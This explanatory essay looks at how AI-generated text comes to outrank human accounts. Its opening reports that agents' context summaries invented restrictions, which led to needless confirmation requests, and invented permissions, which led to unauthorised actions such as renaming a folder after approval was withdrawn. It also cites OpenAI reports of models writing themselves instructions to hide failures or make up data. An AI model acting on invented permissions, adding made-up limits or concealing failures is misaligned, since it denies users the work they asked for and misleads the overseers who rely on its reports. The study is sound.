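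On new tasks, two AI readers confirmed an unsupported restriction in 1.2% of one small model's summaries and 2.4% of another's, and an unsupported permission in 0.1% and 1.3%, respectively. The true rates may be higher, because the AI readers saw only summaries that a simple program had flagged. Chu, a human reader, checked 60 of their judgements and agreed with 78%. In most of the disagreements, Chu found more problems than the AI readers had.

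In one case, Ben Mehta, who had the right to decide, approved renaming a folder and withdrew his approval two steps later. According to the agent's own summary, he had approved it once a maintenance window opened. Chu restored the task to the moment of compaction and ran it four times from that summary. The agent renamed the folder in two of the runs. When Chu replaced the sentence about the approval with neutral filler, the agent did not rename the folder in any run.

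This pattern held when Chu combined two sets of reruns with false permissions. Removing the sentences cut the number of runs with unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 out of 120, and agents with the full history took no unauthorised actions. But Chu decided to combine the sets after seeing the results, and a later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 out of 48.

The evidence on restrictions is weaker. In the main test, which Chu specified in advance, agents were expected to ask for confirmation less often once the false restriction was gone. They asked in 126 of 148 runs with the original summary and 119 without the restriction, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.58). A follow-up found a larger drop, from 121 to 106 of 156, but it depended heavily on a few tasks.

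One likely reason is that many of these restrictions began with a real refusal. An agent would ask to publish in the wrong place, the system would refuse, and the summary would record that publishing needed approval. With that sentence removed, the agent still didn't know where it was allowed to publish. When Chu added the correct permission, the agent asked for confirmation in only 43 of the 148 runs.

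Changing the agent's standing instructions helped more. Chu replaced the sentence "Some actions need approval" with one saying that only actions named in the rules or the user's request need approval. On new tasks, the share of summaries with unsupported restrictions fell from 1.8% to 0.3%, and agents still asked for required approvals about as often as before. This fix suits tasks where every requirement is written down, because it could otherwise stop an agent from asking when it should.

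These were small models on artificial tasks, but according to Chu, OpenAI has reported similar problems in its own training runs. A model wrote instructions to itself in its summaries, and in one case it then followed restrictions it had invented. A second OpenAI report described summaries containing instructions to hide failures or make up missing data. OpenAI flagged such instructions in 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's, and said better grading during training later reduced them.

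### Measuring a preference for generated text

Models now also choose between documents, for example when an employer uses one to compare job applications. If a model usually picks the generated text, that text may be better. To rule this out, researchers give the model two versions of the same content, one written by a person and one by a model. They vary the order because many models favour a text for its position. They also need to account for quality independently of the model, usually by asking human readers to choose or by adjusting statistically for features such as vocabulary and length.

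In 2025, Laurito and colleagues had five models write descriptions of 109 products, 100 research papers and 250 films, then had the same models choose between the generated descriptions and human ones. For products, each of the five models chose GPT-4's descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges chose GPT-4's only 36% of the time. The researchers called the models' preference *AI–AI bias*.

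Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the results and found no clear evidence that models favoured their own writing. The analysis compared how often models chose their own descriptions with how often they chose another model's. It allowed for the fact that some models wrote descriptions that every model liked, and that some were more inclined than others to choose generated text. For products, after these adjustments, models chose their own descriptions 78.8% of the time and another model's 77.5% of the time. Across all three subjects, the difference was 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). The data would very probably have revealed a difference of five points but could easily have missed one of two or three.

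The order of the texts had a much larger effect. Where the records allowed a check, position alone decided a median of 40% of the choices. Because the models were given every pair in both orders, the order effect mostly pulled the results towards 50% and didn't create the preference for generated text. Żatuchin has a commercial interest in the question because he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, but the analysis uses public data that others can check.

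The five models date from 2024 or earlier, and Żatuchin's review of later work finds no general rule about self-preference. One study of 20 models found that eight favoured their own output and nine favoured other models' output. Another found that strong models often preferred their own answers to checkable questions because those answers were right. In an experiment where models answered questions from short passages, they tended to favour passages they had written. But those passages also repeated what the models already treated as true, so the experiment can't separate a preference for familiar wording from agreement with the content.

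### Job applications

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested the same preference in résumé screening, where it could keep someone from getting an interview. They took 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were widely used. From each, they removed the short opening summary of the candidate's career, had a model write a new one from the rest of the résumé, and asked the same model which of the two summaries was better.

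They measured bias as the difference between two probabilities:

bias = P(model picks its own summary) − P(model picks the human summary)

A model with no preference would score 0. The larger models showed a bias of 67% to 82% after adjustment for features of the text such as length, tone and vocabulary. GPT-4o scored 82%, which means it would pick its own summary over the human one about 91 times in 100.

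Such an adjustment can miss differences in quality, so Xu and colleagues also asked 18 people to judge some of the pairs. All three models in this comparison still tended to choose their own summary when people preferred the human one. When choosing between two generated summaries, the models showed a weaker and less consistent bias toward their own, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries. This fits Żatuchin's finding that the preference for generated text is mostly shared across models.

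In a simulated hiring round, a model chose four of ten résumés for interview. Five had summaries written by people, and the other five described the same candidates but had summaries written by the same model. Depending on the occupation, the résumés with generated summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted. The effect is probably smaller in real hiring, because applicants don't compete against rewritten copies of their own résumés and rarely know which model the employer uses.

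Two simple changes reduced the bias:

| Model | No change | Told to ignore who wrote the text | Majority vote with two small models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
| LLaMA 3.3-70B | 79% | 30% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

The small models had shown little or no bias of their own. But they may still judge résumés poorly, so a vote could reduce the bias but produce worse shortlists.

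This is not strictly authority inversion, because the two summaries need not contradict each other. An applicant can rank lower without anyone disputing what they wrote. But if a model has to choose between a person's account and a generated one that contradicts it, a preference this strong could lead it to favour the generated one for reasons unrelated to evidence.

### Search results

Before a person or a model can compare two documents, a search program has to find them. Many such programs, called *retrievers*, turn the query and each passage into a list of numbers, or vector. They rank passages by how well the two vectors match:

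score(*q*, *d*) = *h*(*q*) · *h*(*d*)

Here *h*(*q*) is the vector for the query and *h*(*d*) is the vector for the passage. Researchers had noticed that retrievers often ranked generated passages above human-written ones with the same meaning, and called this *source bias*. Two studies from 2026 trace much of this bias to training.

In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections that held a human and a generated version of each passage. Five had been trained on large sets of passages marked as relevant to particular queries. These five favoured generated text on nearly every collection, while the other eight had no consistent preference. When Huang and colleagues trained three of the eight on MS MARCO, a standard set of this kind, those three also favoured generated text on most collections.

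Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, found the same reversal. Before this training, the retriever Contriever scored 22% higher on human passages about scientific claims than on generated ones. Afterwards, it scored 29% higher on the generated passages. But another retriever, E5, already strongly favoured generated text on those claims, and training on MS MARCO weakened that preference without removing it.

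Huang and colleagues think that retrievers learn a shortcut from the marked passages. Passages that people mark as relevant tend to be more fluent than the rest and to use slightly more specific words, as do generated passages. A retriever that learns to reward these features will favour generated text even when it is no more relevant. The vectors support this account, since the average difference between relevant and irrelevant passages pointed in a similar direction to the difference between generated and human-written ones.

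Fluency alone, however, explains little of the bias. Huang and colleagues measured fluency by how well a language model could predict a passage, and found correlations of only −0.033 to −0.021 with retrievers' scores. Xion and Nejdl tried a measure based on the retrievers themselves, but it matched relevance hardly better than chance. The shortcut probably involves several features. Huang and colleagues reduced the bias either by balancing these features in the training examples or by removing the shared direction from the vectors during a search.

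The retailer may keep the analyst's notes in the same archive as the report that contradicts them. If somebody searches the archive long after the meeting to find out when the delays began, the company's search program may rank the report above the notes. Neither study tested passages that contradicted each other, so nobody knows how often a generated error would outrank a correct human note.

### Why models can also favour people

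Some evidence points the other way, as models often score a text higher when its label names a human author. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked three recent models (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon) to score the writing quality of 90 generated texts from 0 to 10. Popov changed only the filename, so the same text might be "from Sergey" in one trial and "from ChatGPT" in another.

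All three models scored text 0.11 to 0.13 points lower on average when the filename named an AI system. But when the filename named nobody, two of them favoured text from their own model family. GPT-6.1 Sol scored such text 0.34 points higher than expected and Gemini 4 Argon 0.55 points higher, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored its own family's text 0.28 points lower.

These preferences can coexist because the label and the wording affect the score separately. A generated text's wording can raise its score while an AI label lowers it. If the text carries a person's name instead, the name and the wording can both raise the score, as with the analyst's report, which a model wrote but which carries her name.

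The label effect is small and unstable. When Popov used four texts of his own instead, Claude Sonnet 5.5 on average preferred the AI labels, and the effects varied between texts. He also put the filename in the prompt instead of uploading a file, and a small check suggested that this affected the scores. All the texts in the larger test came from models, so that test can't show whether these three models still prefer generated writing to human writing, as the older models did.

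Models also tend to accept what users tell them. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!*, found that six models favoured information in the user's message over conflicting information from a database, even when the user was wrong. Zhang, Qin and Chen found a similar tendency in their sensor study.

A model can favour the user only if it can tell which words are the user's. In a live conversation, the software marks each message with its sender, so if the analyst types that the delays began in March, the model will probably accept it. After compaction, the summary may mention March without recording that she said so, or leave it out.

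## How organisations put a person's name to text nobody checked

The report in the retailer's archive has the analyst's name on it. A manager who opens it next year will assume that she vouches for every sentence, including the claim that the first late deliveries came after the April move. She disagreed with that claim, but the report doesn't show it.

Generated text often gains authority through an ordinary process in which a model drafts it, a person signs it, an office files or publishes it, and later readers rely on the signature. In this way, invented citations have entered court filings, and researchers have received generated reviews of their papers. The signature doesn't show whether the person spent two hours with the sources or only glanced at the first page.

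Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call part of this process *uncertainty laundering*. Someone turns a weakly supported output into a polished document that no longer shows how uncertain the claim was. They also warn that an organisation can keep human review in name while its reviewers lack the time, evidence or authority to do it. The paper is a perspective piece and doesn't estimate how often this happens.

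Suppose a model produces 60 drafts a day and each takes four minutes to check properly. Checking them all would take four hours. A reviewer with one hour can check 15 and must sign the other 45 unread, or else give each draft one minute. If three of the 60 contain a serious error and she picks her 15 at random, on average more than two of the three will go out under her name. Recipients can't tell which documents she checked, so there is only a one-in-four chance that anybody checked the one they received.

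### The football match that never took place

On 6 November 2025 the English football club Aston Villa played Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham with no visiting fans. The city's Safety Advisory Group, which advises the council on event safety, had decided to exclude them on the recommendation of West Midlands Police. In a written report to the group, the police stated that Maccabi had last played in the UK against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place.

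Craig Guildford, then the force's chief constable, traced the error in a January 2026 letter to Parliament's Home Affairs Committee. The committee's report, *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), covers what he and other officers told it. In the table, the "gold" commander sets the strategy for an operation, and the "silver" commander plans how to carry it out.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 September 2025 | The force's intelligence manager used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to find out when Maccabi had last played in the UK. The result reached the silver commander by email the same day and went into his plan. |
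| 17 September | The intelligence manager included the match in a briefing to the first gold meeting. |
| 16 October | The advisory group decided to exclude visiting fans. |
| 24 October | The group met again and received the silver commander's written report, which presented the match as fact. |
| 1 December | Guildford told the committee that the match came from "social media scraping" and not from AI. |
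| 6 January 2026 | Guildford told the committee that the force did not use AI and that the match came from a Google search. |
| 9 January | Guildford learned of the Copilot search. |

The claim had lost any sign of its source by the time it reached the written report. Zhan and colleagues found the same loss in the memories of AI agents, but here people passed the claim along. Guildford may have given the wrong answer in January because another officer had also searched Google for Maccabi's last UK match. The committee accepted that Guildford had not known about Copilot, but criticised him for not finding out after its members asked him directly.

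The force had specialists who might have caught the error. Cooke (2026), the chief inspector of constabulary, found in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* that some material in the force's report had bypassed the force's intelligence structure. The most senior level of the force approved the report, although the officer responsible for intelligence on the operation had no part in preparing it.

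The group had decided on the ban eight days before it received the report, so the invented match did not prompt that decision. According to Cooke, the police did not mention the match in their briefing on 16 October. But the group's chair had promised "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue" on the basis of the report, and the ban stayed in place.

Other generated claims may have mattered more. On 10 October, before the ban, the gold commander sent the chair a letter about disorder in Amsterdam, where Maccabi had played Ajax the previous year. The letter described people being thrown into the river and violence aimed at Muslim communities. The committee reports that some of the letter's questionable information came from an AI search, but the evidence is confidential and the committee doesn't say exactly which claims came from that search.

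The written report went further and accused Maccabi fans of "throwing innocent members of the public into the river". Dutch police told Cooke's inspectors that the only person in the water was a Maccabi supporter, apparently thrown into a canal by members of a pro-Palestinian group. Official Dutch reports, which West Midlands Police had already assessed, confirm this. If the river claim came from Copilot, it comes close to authority inversion, because the force had better evidence and still sent out the generated version.

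AI explains only some of the report's failings. Cooke blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits existing beliefs. The report also said that 5,000 officers had been deployed in Amsterdam. The Dutch police put the number at 1,200, and Guildford later called the higher figure a "professional assumption".

The Dutch police publicly disputed the report only in late November, after the match, when *The Sunday Times* asked them about it. Correcting it required a newspaper's questions, a parliamentary inquiry and an inspection, during which someone from the force told the inspectors that the West Ham match was "an AI hallucination".

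### Books that nobody wrote

A report by the consultancy Deloitte for the Australian government mixed real research with invented references. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the firm in December 2024 to review the computer system that applies penalties to jobseekers. The final report, dated 4 July 2025, credited the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford with two books she never wrote, and cited one of them on five pages.

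In a letter that Australia's Department of Finance later released, Deloitte explained that its staff had used ChatGPT and the firm's own AI tool for only two tasks, both just before publishing the report. They used the tools to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations, for which they supplied draft citations and the full list of sources. Staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. If the invented books were not on the source list, comparing the citations with the list would have exposed them.

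A welfare academic found the errors, and a journalist reported them to the employment department on 22 August, seven weeks after the date on the report. Crawford had confirmed that the books did not exist. The academic also objected that the report cited a real article by Terry Carney under the wrong title. Deloitte had used it to support a recommendation about software design, but the article argues against excessive conditions on welfare payments.

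Crawford's account was quickly accepted, and Deloitte apologised to the department and began a review. The case is mainly one of overreliance, since there is no sign that anyone at Deloitte had questioned the books and been overruled.

Deloitte told the Department of Finance that it had informed its client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, of the cause of the errors. The client department replied that Deloitte had "at no point" told it that generative AI was responsible. The department had agreed to the use of AI to analyse computer code, but Deloitte acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use. The department asked Deloitte to repay the last instalment of the fee, A$97,587.11, and later confirmed that Deloitte would do so, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025).

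Deloitte supplied a corrected version of its report on 26 September and stood by the findings and recommendations. Its covering letter lists a new passage on the approved use of AI to analyse code, but none on the use of AI that had caused the errors. On its page for the new version, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review Final Report* (2025), the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations describes the changes as "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes".

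### A detector's score against a student's word

People can also give a model's score more weight than an author's word. In November 2024 Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism at Adelphi University in New York, handed in a history essay he had worked on with a university tutor. His professor ran it through Turnitin, a program that estimates how much of a text is AI-generated, and got a score of 100%. Newby denied using AI to write it. His parents ran the essay through two other detectors, and both gave a score of 0%.

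The professor reported Newby to the university's academic integrity officer, who treated the report as a finding. The officer sent Newby a notice of violation and ordered him to attend a workshop on plagiarism. According to the notice, the professor "has found you responsible". The professor was surprised and wrote to Newby the next day that he had expected the officer's team to consider the file and reach its own decision.

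Newby appealed, but the same officer handled the appeal and replied that a group of faculty had reviewed the report and found the professor's evidence sufficient. The finding stood for almost 14 months, until a judge annulled it in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026). The judge held that the professor's email undermined the accusation, that the officer had ignored the results from the other detectors, and that an appeal to the person who made the decision was not meaningful. The university had also denied Newby an adviser of his choice.

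The court did not decide who wrote the essay, so the case doesn't prove that the score was wrong. The professor reported that Newby admitted using Grammarly, a writing aid with AI features, but Newby said in his petition that he had denied using it to write the essay. Still, the university accepted one program's score over Newby's account, although two similar programs gave the opposite result.

The Office of the Independent Adjudicator, which handles student complaints in England and Wales, describes a case with a clearer outcome in *AI and academic misconduct*. A detector had flagged an essay by another student with autism, who supplied planning notes in response. The panel did not rely on the detector alone, as it also read the essay and compared it with the student's other work. It found misconduct and gave the essay a mark of zero. The adjudicator ruled that the panel had not properly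 considered the notes, and when the university looked at the case again, it found no misconduct.

Sometimes the text itself gives a university good reason for doubt. In another case that the Office of the Independent Adjudicator summarised, a flagged essay contained references that did not exist. The student blamed poor note-taking and provided earlier drafts and the correct sources. The university upheld the accusation without explaining why it found this evidence unconvincing, and later agreed to reconsider.

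An author's explanation can also change when somebody else writes it down. In *Catching the wrong students*, Aformeziem (2026) describes a non-native English-speaking student who told a misconduct panel about looking up synonyms on Google. The panel recorded this as a confession to paraphrasing with AI.

### Who takes the blame

In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that people can take the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails, which protects the technology's reputation. She called this a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic, and the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had had few chances to practise because of automation. Much of the blame then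 fell on them.

The reviewer with 60 drafts and one hour could easily end up in this position. If one of the 45 drafts she didn't read causes harm, it will have her name on it, not the name of the manager who gave her one hour for four hours' work. She could refuse to sign unread drafts only if her employer would accept 15 drafts a day instead of 60.

The police case fits the idea less well. In August 2026 the IOPC, the police watchdog for England and Wales, announced it was investigating a staff member for possible gross misconduct. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The committee had seen evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised. Nobody forced the person who ran the search to rely on Copilot, and a fixture list would have settled the question in minutes.

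The IOPC is also investigating Guildford, who retired in January, and a senior officer for possible gross misconduct, and two other senior officers for possible misconduct. It has made no findings against them. Guildford's case is perhaps harder to judge, because he had the power to demand a check but did not know that the force had used an AI assistant.

### How common is unchecked use?

Nobody knows how many signed documents contain generated text that no one checked, but many workers admit to relying on such text. The main evidence is a survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025). Two of its researchers report that 66% of employees who use AI at work had relied on its output without evaluating it (Lockey and Gillespie, 2025, *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra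 work*).

The 66% applies only to employees who intentionally used AI at work. They made up 58% of the more than 32,000 workers surveyed in 47 countries, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*. Together the two figures suggest that about 38% of all employees had relied on unchecked output. The 66% includes people who did so once, perhaps for a meeting invitation, as well as people who do it every day.

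Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* reports that almost half of employees said they had used AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies. A manager may therefore sign a text without knowing that an employee used AI to help write it.

The researchers collected these answers between November 2024 and January 2025 (Melbourne Business School, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025), and habits may have changed since. Newer figures come from smaller surveys of American workers by companies that sell AI products. In one by the résumé-building service Resume Now, 35% said they reviewed AI output rarely or only occasionally before using it (CPA Practice Advisor, *AI Slop Survey*, 2026). The software company WalkMe found that the share who admitted passing off AI-generated work as their own fell from 48.7% in 2025 to 32.5%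 in 2026 (Fortune, *Workers are lying less about AI*, 2026). More people may now disclose their use of AI, but the drop doesn't show that they check the output more carefully.

### Haven't people always signed things they hadn't read?

Managers signed letters unread long before language models existed, and Bainbridge warned in 1983 that people could fill in a log without noticing the numbers. None of the cases above involved a large number of drafts. The police had seven weeks between the Copilot search and their written report to check the match, but apparently nobody thought it was their job.

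Volume still matters, because people who write a text themselves have read it at least once. If each of the 60 daily drafts took a person 40 minutes to write, the batch would take 40 hours, or a full day's work for five people. Even if the reviewer checked none of the drafts, each one's writer would have had a chance to notice a wrong date. When a model writes the batch, the reviewer's hour may be the only time anyone spends reading it.

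A short review is less useful when the text is fluent, because a reviewer in a hurry looks for signs of trouble, such as a missing page number or a note to check a title. Deloitte's staff asked AI tools to complete their citations, and the published report gave a publisher, a year and page numbers for a book that did not exist. If the citation had been left incomplete, the reviewer would have known to check it.

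Outsiders could discover the police and Deloitte errors because football results and lists of an author's books are public. The month a retailer's lorries began arriving late is not public information, so if the analyst's report is wrong about it, the people most likely to notice are those who were there, and one of them is already named on the report.

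## When deferring to a model is justified

An author who always trusted herself over the draft would often be wrong, as the analyst would have been about the penalty total. When a model is right more often than the person using it, overriding it usually reduces accuracy. Shaw and Nave accept that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational" and that deferring to a statistically superior system can even be the best policy.

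### How accurate does the model have to be?

Their first experiment allows a rough estimate. Access to the assistant raised people's accuracy by about 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by about 15 when it was wrong. If the assistant is right on a share *q* of the puzzles, access changes accuracy on average by

25*q* − 15(1 − *q*)

This is zero when 40*q* = 15, or *q* = 0.375. People would therefore gain on average from any assistant that was right more than 37.5% of the time. (The unrounded figures give about 36%.)

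The threshold is lower than the 45.8% that people scored alone because participants caught some of the assistant's errors. It applies to people who have access to an assistant and can choose whether to follow it. The two changes are averages over all trials, including the many in which participants didn't open the chat, although Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents them as what happened when participants consulted the AI. By contrast, someone who copied the assistant every time would score *q*, and would do better than people working alone only if the assistant was right more than 45.8% of the time.

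The same figures support deference more strongly when the assistant is good. If it were right 90% of the time and people used it as they did in the experiment, they would solve about 67% of the puzzles (0.9 × 71.0 + 0.1 × 31.5). Someone who copied every answer would solve 90%. Most of the difference would come from puzzles on which people never asked the assistant.

This calculation assumes that people would treat a very good assistant much as they treated one that was wrong half the time. It also assumes that losing a right answer is no worse than missing one. If losing a right answer did five times as much harm as gaining one did good, the break-even equation would be 25*q* = 75(1 − *q*), and the threshold would rise to 75%.

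The hardest assumption to satisfy is that your question resembles those used to measure *q*. A model could answer 95% of general questions about retail logistics correctly and still have no information about when particular lorries reached a particular warehouse.

### Should a better source replace your own reasons?

Zagzebski's *pre-emption thesis* is the most deferential view. She holds that an authority's belief is a reason that "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p". A review of her book *Epistemic Authority* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that she modelled this on Joseph Raz's account of political authority. The reason doesn't depend on what the authority believes, so if your doctor had reached the opposite diagnosis, you would have had the same reason to accept it. The thesis does require you to first judge conscientiously that believing the authority will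 serve you better than working the matter out yourself.

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out the main argument for deferring to AI. If a source reliably outperforms you, mixing in your own opinion can only lower the accuracy of the result towards your own.

Some philosophers doubt that a program can be an authority, because one traditional view requires an authority to have beliefs and be able to explain them. Rico Hauswald argued in 2025 for a functional view, which requires only that an authority be better placed to provide reliable knowledge. The thesis *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* classes his work as an attempt to revise existing concepts to suit AI. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) takes the opposing view that even a highly accurate AI system can't have genuine expertise.

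The functional view seems good enough in practice. A thermometer has no beliefs either, and people sensibly rely on it. Lange also treats authority as relative to a person and a subject, so a model could be an authority for the analyst on tax law but not on her own warehouse visit.

Lange accepts that some AI systems could be authorities but rejects pre-emption. He thinks users may assume that a system's output already accounts for their reasons when it doesn't, like the clinicians who supposed the model must know something they didn't. He also objects that a doctor who drops her own reasoning in favour of an unexplained output is left with no reasoning at all.

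He therefore defends a *total-evidence view*, on which a model's output counts as one reason among others. His actual rule is more deferential than that sounds. Users defer to a proven system by default, and hold back or reconsider only in these cases:

- The question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved itself.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
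- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

The last exception fits the analyst, who had been to the warehouse. But it is easy to abuse, because anybody who dislikes an answer can claim to have information the model lacks. She should at least be able to identify that information, such as a dated note or a conversation with a driver. Lange thinks few current systems deserve deference by default. Narrow medical-imaging systems come closest, provided they have been through rigorous clinical testing.

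### One disagreement in numbers

Suppose an author has to choose between A and B and is 70% confident in A. A model that answers 90% of such questions correctly has independently arrived at B. On the pre-emption view, she sets aside her own reasons and relies only on the model's accuracy, so she gives A a 10% chance.

To weigh all the evidence, imagine 100 such questions. A is correct in 70 of them, and the model wrongly answers B in 7 of those. B is correct in the other 30, and the model answers B in 27. The model therefore answers B 34 times in all, and A is correct in 7 of the 34:

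P(A | model answers B) = (0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.07 / 0.34 ≈ 0.21

She should switch to B on either view, but a 21% chance of being wrong may justify an hour's checking when a 10% chance would not. The two views lead to different answers only if she starts out more than 90% confident in A. If she starts at 95%, weighing the evidence leaves A with a probability of about 68%, while pre-emption still leaves it at 10%.

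Weighing is better than pre-emption in theory because it uses more information. The best defence of pre-emption is that people weigh badly. Suppose the author feels 95% sure but is right only 70% of the time when she feels that way. She will keep A whenever the model answers B, and be wrong in 27 of every 34 disagreements. Shaw and Nave's results suggest that such overconfidence is a risk, since access to the assistant made participants more confident than its answers warranted.

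The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argues in *To preempt or not to preempt* against always adding an authority's reasons to your own, and against always replacing your own with them. That seems right. An author who can point to her evidence, or knows how often she has been right before, can weigh that against the model's answer. If she has only a strong feeling, and the model has a good record on that kind of question, she will usually do better to defer.

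### When the model only rephrases the author's notes

The 21% depends on the model having reached its answer independently. The analyst's model had only her notes, which put the first late deliveries in March. Suppose it garbles one date in 50. It would do so equally often whether the delays really began in March or in April, because nothing about the lorries reached it except through her. If she was 70% confident of March before reading the draft, the calculation becomes

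(0.7 × 0.02) / (0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.02) = 0.7

She should be exactly as confident as before, even if the model was right 90% of the time on questions where it had evidence of its own.

Agreement is equally uninformative. If the draft had put the start in March, a colleague who mistook it for an independent source that is right 90% of the time would have counted the analyst's judgment twice, raising his confidence from 70% to about 95%.

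Christoph Jäger raises a related objection to Zagzebski in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016). He argues that pre-emption causes particular trouble when a person and an authority already share a belief, perhaps for the same reasons. An analyst who followed the thesis would discard her warehouse visit as a reason for believing March and rely on the draft, which is based on that same visit.

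A model can still help with the notes by totaling the penalty payments correctly or flagging two entries that conflict, and she can then check the sum or reread the entries. It may also have general knowledge, for instance that warehouse moves often disrupt deliveries. That is some evidence for April, but much weaker than the word of someone who talked to the drivers.

### Uninformed, informed and misinformed deference

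Asking a model to confirm its own answer may add no evidence that the answer is correct. In the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, two lawyers submitted a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. When others questioned the cases, one of the lawyers asked ChatGPT whether they were real, and it replied that they were. The court sanctioned both lawyers and their firm.

Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, use the case to argue that accuracy alone can't show whether reliance is justified. They distinguish three kinds of deference. In *uninformed* deference, people accept an output because that is easiest. In *informed* deference, the system gives them reliable signals that they can interpret, and in *misinformed* deference the signals mislead them. They consider misinformed deference especially damaging because it can mislead even people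 who are paying attention. The lawyer who asked for confirmation seems to be an example, though he could have looked the cases up.

Follow rates can't separate these kinds, because they don't record why someone accepted an answer.

Citations can also misinform. Karnatak and colleagues cite a test of three commercial legal research tools. The tools gave false or unsupported answers to 17% to 33% of queries, and some of those answers cited real cases that did not support the claim. A lawyer can expose an invented case by searching for it, but has to read and analyse a real one to see that it is irrelevant.

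Even an accurate signal is useful only to people who can interpret it. When AVA-AI, a research assistant for professionals, could draw on only about 50 reports, it declined to answer 40% to 70% of questions, and users took this as a sign that it wasn't very capable. After the collection grew to more than 4,000 World Bank reports, it declined fewer than 10%, and users could then take a refusal to mean that the evidence was too thin.

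Karnatak and colleagues consider deference justified only when a system makes its limits clear, lets users inspect and challenge its answers, and gives proper weight to what users know. Strength in one respect can't make up for weakness in another. They illustrate the last requirement with a benchmark in which five models received the same clinical facts from either a supposed patient or a supposed physician. The physician got more complete guidance. In one example, a psychiatrist received detailed advice on safely reducing a dose, while a patient asking about the same problem received a generic referral.

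These requirements may be too strict as a test of whether a belief is reasonable. People are justified in trusting a calculator that gives no warning about its limits, because calculators have an excellent record on arithmetic. They might also be justified in trusting a language model with a comparable record on a narrow task.

### Who needs to understand the answer?

*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) distinguishes *reliabilist* knowledge, which comes from a dependable source, from *reflective* knowledge, which also requires understanding why the answer is true. The calculator's user would have the first kind. Nobody can have reflective knowledge of everything. Commuters cross a bridge without checking the engineering, and the engineers rely on equations that other people established.

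According to Hila, this arrangement works only if people meet the higher standard in their own field and keep checking how reliable their sources are elsewhere. If the engineers took the bridge calculations from a model without understanding them, the commuters would be relying on people who had also taken them on trust. The answers might still be right, but no one involved could tell when they were wrong.

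Deference can therefore be reasonable for a reader and unreasonable for the author, even when the model and its accuracy are the same. A manager who wasn't at the warehouse has to take the delivery dates from somebody, and he is relying on the analyst to know them. The break-even calculation leaves this out because it counts only right answers.

In 2026, language models produced new mathematics, which counts against Hila's further claim that they can only pass on knowledge whose basis people have already established.

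### Proofs that anyone can check

On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for the minimum-spanning-tree problem, which asks for the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The algorithm runs in time proportional to the size of the network and makes no random choices. Computer scientists had looked for such an algorithm for decades. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog that month that the three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's 6.2 Astra. The three researchers verified, simplified and clarified those ideas.

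A specialist who follows the argument can understand why the algorithm works without knowing how often Astra is right about spanning trees. Other researchers now work in a similar way. *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026) discloses that the ideas behind two of its theorems came from discussions with ChatGPT-6 Astra, and that the human authors verified the content. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), which cites the spanning-tree result and also acknowledges help from Astra, comes with files that let readers check its shortest-path results by computer.

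Anthropic went further on 2 December, when it published a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the *invariant subspace problem*. The problem concerns infinite-dimensional Hilbert spaces, which generalise ordinary geometry. When you rotate a ball, the axis stays where it is. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator, a well-behaved kind of transformation, similarly maps some closed part of the space into itself, other than the zero point and the whole space. Claude's paper proves that the answer is no by constructing an operator that has no such part.

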